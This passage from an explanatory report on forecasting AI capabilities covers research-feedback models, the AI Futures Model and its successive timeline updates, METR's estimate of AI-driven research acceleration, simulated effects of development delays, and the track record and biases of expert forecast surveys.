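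Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, $g_A = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. With a fixed amount of research, this rate falls as *A* rises. It stays constant only if research grows fast enough to offset the rising difficulty, which means $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of research. Steady progress in the past may therefore have required a research workforce that more than doubled every year, so it doesn't show that progress would stay steady without such growth.

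Once AI systems do research themselves, better algorithms let the same chips supply more AI research labour, which in turn improves the algorithms. The effect of this feedback depends on the returns to research, *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. With the same chips and people, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

A simplified case shows how much the exact value of *r* matters. Suppose AI does all the research, nobody duplicates effort (*λ* = 1), and the first doubling of efficiency takes nine months. Each later doubling then takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. With *r* = 2, the next two doublings take 6.4 and 4.5 months, and efficiency in the formula becomes infinite after about 31 months. With *r* = 1.07, each doubling takes only 4% less time than the last, and efficiency becomes infinite after about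 17 years. With *r* = 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. Real efficiency cannot become infinite, but all three values of *r* lie within the range of published estimates.

### What we know about the inputs

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It judged that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest limits. Growth could then continue at about that rate until near the end of the decade. Data could become a limit earlier, but the AI Futures Model has no separate term for data and assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms.

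Tadepalli pools four estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency to get about 2.5-fold a year. The main estimate is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after subtracting hardware improvements. Estimates from different sources differ by a factor of ten. Researchers are easier to count, and staff numbers at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022.

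The hardest input to measure is how much AI already speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) found that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing code to serve models. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which iXBT reports was 62% more than in September.

Activity and spending don't translate directly into progress because research has many possible bottlenecks, as OpenAI said in its September report on the same subject. A survey of 101 of its research staff comes closer to the quantity that a simulation needs. iXBT reports that OpenAI asked staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of their computing power. These answers imply that having the agents is equivalent to multiplying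 a team's labour by about 1.7 (1/0.6), but its computing power by only about 1.4 (1/0.7). The answers are opinions about a short period, and staff also said that people still came up with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models.

What AI researchers call research taste includes choosing what to try, designing experiments and interpreting their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the last two skills in 20 models on eight research tasks and compared the models with 24 human experts, at least two per task. So that differences in programming skill would not affect the result, models and experts only described the experiments they wanted, and the same coding agent ran them for everyone, on one Nvidia H100 chip for at most 40 hours.

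The score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert on a task needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a result and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The frontier models' multiplier has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

However, the acceleration depends on the measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final results, ignoring how soon each model got there, the models' scores relative to the experts had doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both findings can be right because an expert may hardly be improving late in a run, so a model that finishes slightly ahead could have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. The tasks also have quick feedback and clear scores, which is less true of deciding how to train a frontier model.

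METR has made the broadest estimate, which covers the overall pace of progress at Anthropic. According to the AI commentator Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and probably between 1.3 and 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. They stress that making each employee 1.7 times as productive would speed up progress by much less, because the extra labour would still have to share the same chips.

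Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence. Part of the estimate also rests on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump followed by the old rate.

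| Input | Central estimate | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation, growth per year | 4–5× | not given | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | Tadepalli |
| Research staff, growth per year | 2.4× | 1.9–3.2× | Tadepalli |
| Frontier companies' revenue, growth per year | 4.1× | not given | AI Futures Project |
| Best model's compute multiplier from research taste | 2.3× | 1.15–4.37× | Jaffe and Sherburn |
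| Pace of progress at Anthropic relative to 2024–25 | 2× | 1.3–3× | METR, via Lifland and colleagues |

The ranges are of different kinds. The range for research taste is a statistical interval, Tadepalli chose his to span the published evidence, and METR's covers values it judged would not be surprising.

### From the brain to benchmarks

A forecaster also needs to know how much effective compute a given ability requires. Early forecasters used the human brain as a guide. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain in operations per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010, a date he later changed to 2040. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, and added a forecast of algorithmic progress. Her median forecast was 2050.

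Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model kept this kind of threshold but added research feedback. It splits AI research into many tasks, and AI systems take over more of them as effective compute grows. The simulation calculates how long it takes to go from automating 20% of tasks to 100%, and Davidson thought there was about an even chance that it would take less than three years. With his preferred settings, AI reached human level in 2040.

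Computation and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson assumed. The AI Futures Project reports that, with the newer data, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Updating the inputs alone moved the date by roughly a decade, so a good causal model with outdated inputs can be as wrong as an outdated trend.

### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The AI Futures Project replaced the brain with benchmarks. Its model follows two abilities, coding and research taste, because its main purpose is to simulate the automation of AI research. One run of the original version, from December 2025, goes roughly like this:

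1. The program draws values for the uncertain inputs. They include the current doubling time of the time horizon, the horizon at which AI could replace all of a company's programmers, and how quickly research taste improves.
2. It converts that horizon into a threshold of effective compute. Later doublings of the horizon may need less additional compute than earlier ones, on the argument that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length.
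3. It moves forward through time. Physical computation and the human workforce follow their own forecasts, whose growth can slow down. The program works out how much coding AI can do at the current level of effective compute, how many experiments the company can run, and how much it learns from them. This determines the next improvement in algorithms.
4. It records when the run reaches each milestone.

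The first milestone is an Automated Coder, which could replace the project's entire coding staff. Coding gradually becomes less important after that, because faster programmers soon run out of chips for their experiments. The next milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches the best human's. The last is superintelligence, which the group defines as an AI system that is twice as far ahead of the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, as the best humans are ahead of the median professional.

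Some runs go from the best human researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the feedback fades and further progress depends on getting more chips. The fastest runs usually contain what the group calls a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last. This happens when taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own estimate of taste into the model, the share of runs with such a singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

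The forecasters use their own judgment to adjust the model's results before publishing a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, got a median of late 2030 for full coding automation from his own settings and moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. His final 80% interval ran from 2027 to 2085. He made his forecast for the later stages faster. In 43% of his runs, AI went from full coding automation to superintelligence within three years, but he put the probability at 60% because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

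The model is less useful for forecasting a profile of many abilities. Its milestones for general capability are only rough conversions from AI research ability, and it includes nothing specific on robotics or social interaction. A forecaster could use its effective compute as a common input for all nine of the OECD's abilities, but would need a separate curve relating compute to each ability.

### Four forecasts in eleven months

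The December 2025 version put full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, mainly because the group had changed how it modelled the automation of research, and only slightly because of new data. The group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the forecasts in response to new measurements, adding METR's new task collection and three recent models. Lifland cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 to 4.5 months, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, cut his to 4 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for an Automated Coder from 3 years to 1 year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from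 early 2032 to mid-2030.

At a constant doubling time of four months, lowering the requirement from 3 years to 1 year means it is met only about six months sooner. Lifland's median moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update lists no change in Lifland's requirement, so the doubling time was probably the more important input.

By August the group had less confidence in the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed out that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to set the threshold, by the leading AI company's revenue or by coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They prefer coding uplift.

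In the simple version of this method, uplift minus 1 doubles at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and a required uplift of 20. With these values, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The required uplift is then reached in about May 2028.

The calculation is weakest in its estimate of the present uplift. Anthropic's employees put the uplift at 4 on average in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its own result was too low because enthusiastic AI users were less likely to take part. Starting from 4, the same calculation gives September 2027. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound, it gives spring 2030.

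The August forecasts were only slightly earlier than the previous ones. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the three ways of setting the threshold had given him nearly the same date. The group also began to simulate the training runs explicitly, which made the later stages slower because a better algorithm helps only after someone has trained a new model with it.

Less than three months later, METR published its estimate for Anthropic. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, fewer than 4% of runs had AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.

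Filtering runs this way is a legitimate way to update a simulation, but it relies on the least trustworthy part of the model. Fewer than 400 of the 10,000 runs would pass the filter, all of them from the edge of distributions that were partly guesses. Additional evidence also changed the result. When the group required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well, progress was slower and the dates moved later.

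A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and one based on employees' reported speed-ups gave mid-2028. The group weighed all of these estimates and concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Lifland as saying that his median had been about 2030. Zvi puts the chance of arrival in 2027 below 50%.

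### Simulating a delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the simulation model to estimate how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. The median delay was only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

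The number is small because postponing a training run leaves research output *R* almost unchanged, so the company keeps finding better algorithms and can use them when training starts.

Measures that reduce *R* itself have larger effects. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that if this rule stayed in place throughout the automation of research, it would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait delays it by only about four months, because researchers can still use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

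The strongest of these measures is a limit on computing power. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that a 15% cap on the compute companies use for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

These comparisons are probably more reliable than the dates. A modeller can run the same draws with and without the delay, so an error that shifts both dates equally disappears from the difference. Errors in the strength of the feedback don't fully cancel, and the estimated effect of the delay can't be checked directly because nobody will observe the world in which Anthropic started on time. Lifland and the two outside authors agree, but this is weak confirmation because they used the same model.

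### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper has a narrower aim than the AI Futures Model. He examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, a scenario he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion, but he gives no dates.

In older models, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year students could do the work of a leading AI researcher. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a given chip can do on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

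The two conditions are

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} > 1$$

Here $g_\nu$ is the growth rate of efficiency, $g_R$ that of research labour and $g_h$ that of the time horizon. The parameter *s* is the share of horizon growth that comes from software rather than more computation. Tadepalli puts it at 46%, with a range from 31% to 71%. The parameter *k* describes how many research tasks are long. At his central value of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs humans. The parameter *σ* measures how well extra output on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. When *σ* is zero, it can't.

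With the central values, the capability ratio is 3.45, but the efficiency ratio is only 1.07. Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80%.

He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the distributions to cover the published estimates rather than to express how likely each value is. With these distributions, the median capability ratio across the draws is 2.01, far below the 3.45 from the central values, mainly because the ranges for *k* and *σ* extend much further below their central values than above them.

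His calculation of which input matters most is more useful. In his model, knowing the growth of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24% of the uncertainty. Knowing only the growth of the time horizon, the quantity that forecasters have measured most carefully, would remove almost none.

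Tadepalli counts only the computation that runs AI researchers and leaves computation for experiments to future work. In the AI Futures Model, computation for experiments is the scarce resource. If experiments are the bottleneck, an explosion might not happen even when both of Tadepalli's conditions hold.

### When guesses multiply

The main objection to this approach is that many of the inputs are guesses. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". Errors in these guesses also multiply. Suppose a result is the product of six numbers, each typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the result will typically be off by a factor of about 2.7. If the errors are all in the same direction, perhaps because one optimistic person chose all the numbers, the factor is 1.5 to the sixth power, or about 11.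 Feedback makes this worse, because an overestimate of ability raises the estimated rate of progress, which raises the next estimate of ability.

Some guesses also extend far beyond any possible evidence. Lifland originally assumed that the best human researcher's taste is worth 3.7 times the median researcher's. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median and value grows exponentially with taste, the taste of an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would be worth 50 times the median researcher's. That figure can't be checked, because nobody has observed a researcher with taste that good.

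The modellers reply that forecasters make these guesses anyway. Someone who extends a trend line has also assumed something about chip supply and research feedback, but readers can't see the assumption or change it. The AI Futures Model is on a public website where anyone can enter other values. The modellers also say they would trust their own intuition less without a model, because there are too many considerations for anyone to combine reliably in their head.

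That is a good reason to build the model, but not to believe the dates it forecasts. The model's record so far is mixed. In December 2025 the group moved its forecast years later, partly because it expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, METR's estimate suggested that this help was much greater than almost any run had allowed for. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations but could not settle on one. If the true speed-up is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, rather than 2, the model did much better than it now appears.

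Naam thinks the error runs the other way. He argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the time horizon implies. Using coding uplift as the threshold partly avoids this problem, because uplift concerns work inside the companies, but estimates of present uplift range from 1.04 to 4. Better measurements of uplift would help any version of the model. A forecaster whose trend line is wrong learns only that progress was faster or slower than expected, whereas an error in this model at least points to a particular input that someone can measure.

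## The case for using experts' judgement

Neither trend lines nor causal models provide a rate of progress for social interaction, creativity or metacognition. Simulating all nine of the OECD's abilities therefore requires asking experts for these three rates.

People who favour asking experts point out that the other approaches depend on judgement too. The OECD's ratings, the spread of doubling times in the trend-line example and Lifland's adjustments to his model's results were all somebody's opinion. Asking experts directly at least makes it clear whose opinions were used.

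Experts can also consider things that test scores don't yet show. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but fails for tasks that it can't do at all, because there is no trend to extrapolate when every model scores near zero. He reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do at the time, which doesn't include programming, mathematics or image generation. Erdil prefers to estimate how difficult each task is, for example from how much training data exists and how well evolution has equipped humans for it. On that argument, scientific reasoning should be easier for AI than seeing and moving, which evolution has refined for far longer.

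Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They warn that their respondents, though experts in AI, may lack general forecasting skills.

### From three answers to a distribution

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how good the best AI systems will be at social interaction at the end of 2030, measured on the OECD's scale, where 3.5 means halfway from level 3 to level 4. The forecaster asks an expert. In this invented example, she thinks there is a 10% chance that the systems will be below 2.5, an even chance that they will be above or below 3.2, and a 10% chance that they will be above 4.4.

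An ordinary bell curve can't match all three, because 4.4 is further from the middle than 2.5 is. Two half-bells joined at the median can. The 90th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so the upper half needs a standard deviation of 1.2/1.28, or about 0.94. The lower half needs 0.7/1.28, or about 0.55. In each run the program draws a number *z* from a standard bell curve and computes the level as

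$$x = \begin{cases} 3.2 + 0.55\,z & \text{if } z < 0 \\ 3.2 + 0.94\,z & \text{if } z \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

with a floor at 2, the level that AI had already reached in 2024, and a ceiling at 5. A draw of −0.5 gives a level of 2.9, and a draw of 1 gives 4.1. About 20% of runs end at level 4 or higher.

The expert estimates the level at a given date, so the program doesn't need a starting level for social interaction. She has to allow in her answers for whether it started at 2.0 or at 2.9. If the rest of the simulation uses rates, the forecaster can subtract a starting level from her answers and divide by the six years. With a starting level of 2.0, her median is 0.2 levels a year.

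The choice of curve can matter a lot. A single bell curve through the lower two answers would cut the chance of level 4 from 20% to 7%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found errors of this kind in the analysis of real surveys. The analysts had used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers and so can match only two of a respondent's three answers. Where the fit was bad, the curve tended to miss the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. These errors hardly changed the combined result of a large survey, but a simulation that uses five experts has fewer answers to average them out.

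### Asking about the parts separately

Even someone with no firm view on when AI will reach a distant level may know a good deal about one of the factors that affect the timing. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, 2009) used this idea to build a web application called The Uncertain Future. Visitors entered probability distributions for several factors, including how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would continue, how much computation it would take to model the brain, and whether a nuclear war or other disaster would intervene. The program combined the answers into probabilities for different futures, including different arrival dates for human-level AI.

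The site showed relevant experts' estimates next to each entry box. A visitor who understood chips but not nuclear risk could enter their own figure for chips and copy the experts' figure for nuclear risk. Two visitors who disagreed about AI could also find out which component they disagreed on.

Rayhawk and colleagues wanted futurists to stop relying on single storylines, because people are too confident in futures that they can easily picture. Many visitors found that, by their own estimates, the course of events they thought of as the main one had a probability of less than half. For example, if five independent components each have a 70% chance of turning out as expected, all five do so in only 17% of runs.

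Visitors could change the numbers but not the model, which was a fixed network of causes and effects. Someone who thought that modelling the brain had little to do with building AI could not express that view in the model. The AI Futures Project's website has the same limitation, although its components are more closely tied to how companies now build AI.

### Hanson's question about the last twenty years

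In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson used a simpler method that gives a separate rate for each ability. Between 2012 and 2017 he asked about 15 experts how much of the distance to human ability their subfield had covered in the previous 20 years, and whether progress was speeding up. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it 20 years earlier, so that respondents wouldn't redefine it around its successes.

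If a field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years, it needs another 20/*f* − 20 years at the same rate. The last column below shows the result for some of the answers.

| Subfield | Expert, year | Distance covered in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | 0 |
| Language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
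| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts the median of his sample at 372 years from 2020. However, machine learning researchers answered nearly the same question in a larger 2016 survey, and their answers imply only 36 years.

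Much of the difference comes from how long the respondents had worked in their field. Hanson wanted people with at least 20 years' experience. The answers of the eight such respondents in the 2016 survey imply 142 years, while those of the 69 respondents with less than 10 years' experience imply 24. If most of the progress was recent, veterans average it with earlier, slower years that newcomers didn't see. Choosing which period to fit a trend line to raises the same problem, but here the length of each respondent's career determines the period.

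The method did badly on language. At Cardie's rate of one percentage point a year, language processing would have covered 29% of the distance by late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Several of Hanson's experts had noticed an acceleration, as had 67% of the 2016 respondents, but the calculation does not account for it. His question would be more useful if experts also gave a range of future rates, which a simulation could draw from.

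### How the wording changes the answer

Two common ways to ask when something will happen are to fix the probability and ask for the number of years ("By when is there a 50% chance?"), or to fix the number of years and ask for the probability ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes that the two forms are logically equivalent, but researchers gave inconsistent answers to them.

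Experts predict earlier dates when they are given fixed probabilities and asked for years than when they are given fixed years and asked for probabilities. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, the 50% date was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 with fixed years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, likewise found that fixed probabilities made timelines 57% shorter. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulates, the median respondent given fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent given fixed years put the chance within 20 years at 30%. Nobody knows which form of the question is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give both equal weight.

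Replacing "tasks" with "occupations" had an even larger effect. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for automating all tasks but 2116 for all occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, though they suspect that some people answered about when AI would be adopted instead of when automation would be feasible, or changed their minds after thinking about specific jobs such as surgeon. In the next survey, a year later, the gap was still 56 years (2042 and 2098), according to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Counting from 2023, progress would be almost four times as fast in a simulation based on the question about tasks as in one based on the question about occupations.

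Multiple-choice questions have their own problems. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, gave its expert panel slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* report, a critic complained, was that panelists could not answer "none of these". The panelists also predicted which scenario other panelists would choose, but the institute presented their answers as ordinary probabilities. It corrected this after the criticism, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* shows.

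In the worked example, the expert estimates the level for a given date and given probabilities. A careful forecaster would also ask her how likely level 4 is by the end of 2030. If she says 50% instead of something near 20%, her answers are inconsistent and she should reconsider them.

### How the forecasts have scored

Experts' early forecasts were fairly accurate. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's 32 milestones and judged that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right".

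Forecasts made in 2022 did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on 38 questions from a tournament whose 169 participants included experts in the subject and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. On three tests of language models, the experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that AI reached, and the superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the experts had given 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. These four mistakes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models would have made all of them.

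Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and weapons, individual forecasters failed to beat a program that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the program either. That is a good reason to use judgement only for abilities without a usable trend.

A third group did much better. At the start of 2025 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected predictions from 421 readers about the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior and says half expected AI to outdo humans at every task by 2030. The starting scores below include results from OpenAI's o3, which raised three of them.

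| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
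| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents' forecasts were nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their biggest error was on revenue, which grew almost fivefold when many had expected it to double or triple. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest, so accuracy on benchmarks a year ahead is weak evidence of who is right about the longer term.

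The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel, LEAP, has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public regularly since June 2025. Its members take the work seriously. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Their forecasts have still been far too cautious. In a round that closed on December 20, 2025, reported in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% almost immediately. A reader pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, so the score is rough, but the median expert had expected that level to take five years.

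Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, has scored his own forecasts alongside everyone else's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were somewhat closer, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. The actual score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

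He blames two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on the curve that benchmark scores follow it is about as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. An interviewer could warn experts about the second mistake before they answer.

### Too slow or too sure

A forecast can be wrong because its median is too high or too low, or because its range is too narrow. Most of the misses above are the first kind. The second is hard to see in a record of medians, but Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found a way to detect it before the results are in. He asked his readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible result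 could lie inside more than half of them. He found the same overconfidence throughout the survey.

Todd's record seems to show both faults, since only three of five results fell inside his intervals and his other two forecasts were for much slower progress than occurred. Five forecasts are too few to judge the width of his intervals well, though, because perfectly calibrated 80% intervals would contain three or fewer of five results about a quarter of the time.

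The two faults need different corrections, as the social interaction example shows. If 90% intervals contain the true value only half the time, and errors are normally distributed around zero, the spread should be about 2.4 times as wide. Widening the expert's distribution by that factor raises the chance of level 4 from 20% to 36%. Moving the original distribution up by half a level, without widening it, raises that chance to 37%. But widening raises the chance of remaining below level 3 from 36% to 44%, while moving the distribution up lowers it to 10%. So a forecaster who knows only that experts gave too little probability to fast progress can't tell whether to raise the probability of slow progress or lower it sharply.

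Widening the spread also works poorly on a short scale. About 40% of runs then end at the floor of 2 or the ceiling of 5, which is surely not what the expert believes.

### Does a past bias persist?

Experts have a record of underestimating progress, but defenders of their judgement can reasonably reply that a consistent bias is easy to remove. If a panel has always expected half the progress that occurred, a modeller can double its rates, as long as the panel's next error is similar to its past ones.

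There is some evidence that it does for LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, after the panel's earlier misses had become public. The longest time horizon at 80% success was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

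The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate that Kwa and colleagues measured. METR's faster rate for models since 2023 would have given nearly 6 hours. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October thought this was on track. The median expert was apparently still using the old trend. The panel's broader views had also changed only slightly. Over nine months, the experts' average rating of how much AI will matter by 2040 rose by 0.2 on a ten-point scale.

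Outside this panel the bias is less consistent. The 2016 respondents had been about right on the milestones, and when *Forecasting AI Progress* compared the answers 49 people gave in 2016 and 2019, their 50% date for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076. If they expected progress to be too slow in 2016, their 2019 answers were further off, and a correction based on their first answers would have been too small. The AI Digest group would have needed almost no correction on most benchmarks. Doubling the progress they expected would have raised their FrontierMath forecast from 40%, which was almost exactly right, to 56%, and their SWE-bench Verified forecast from 88% to an impossible 104%. Individual forecasters also learn. Todd says that he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts have been more accurate since, so doubling his rates now would correct for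 the same mistakes twice.

A correction is therefore reasonable for a particular panel on questions like those it has already answered. But there are no scored forecasts for social interaction and creativity, the abilities for which judgement is most needed. The forecaster would have to use a correction based on programming and mathematics, which might not apply because forecasters do not underestimate progress in every field. In the 2022 tournament, the same people who were too cautious about AI were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

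Even within AI, forecasting errors differ greatly between abilities. In late 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and 17 years to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though full validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it took about a ninth of the time they expected. The same correction applied to electrical work would have had robots wiring houses by the end of 2025, which did not happen.

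## The case for scenarios without probabilities

People who write scenarios conclude from experts' record of misses that there are some questions for which nobody should give probabilities, rather than that forecasts need a better correction. They use "scenario" to mean a description of one way the future could turn out, with enough detail to test a plan against.

The argument for leaving out probabilities starts from structural uncertainty, the possibility that none of the formulas in a simulation is even roughly right. If that is so, a result of 24% describes only the program, but a minister who reads the figure can't see that. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. Collecting more data or calculating probabilities therefore doesn't resolve deep uncertainty.

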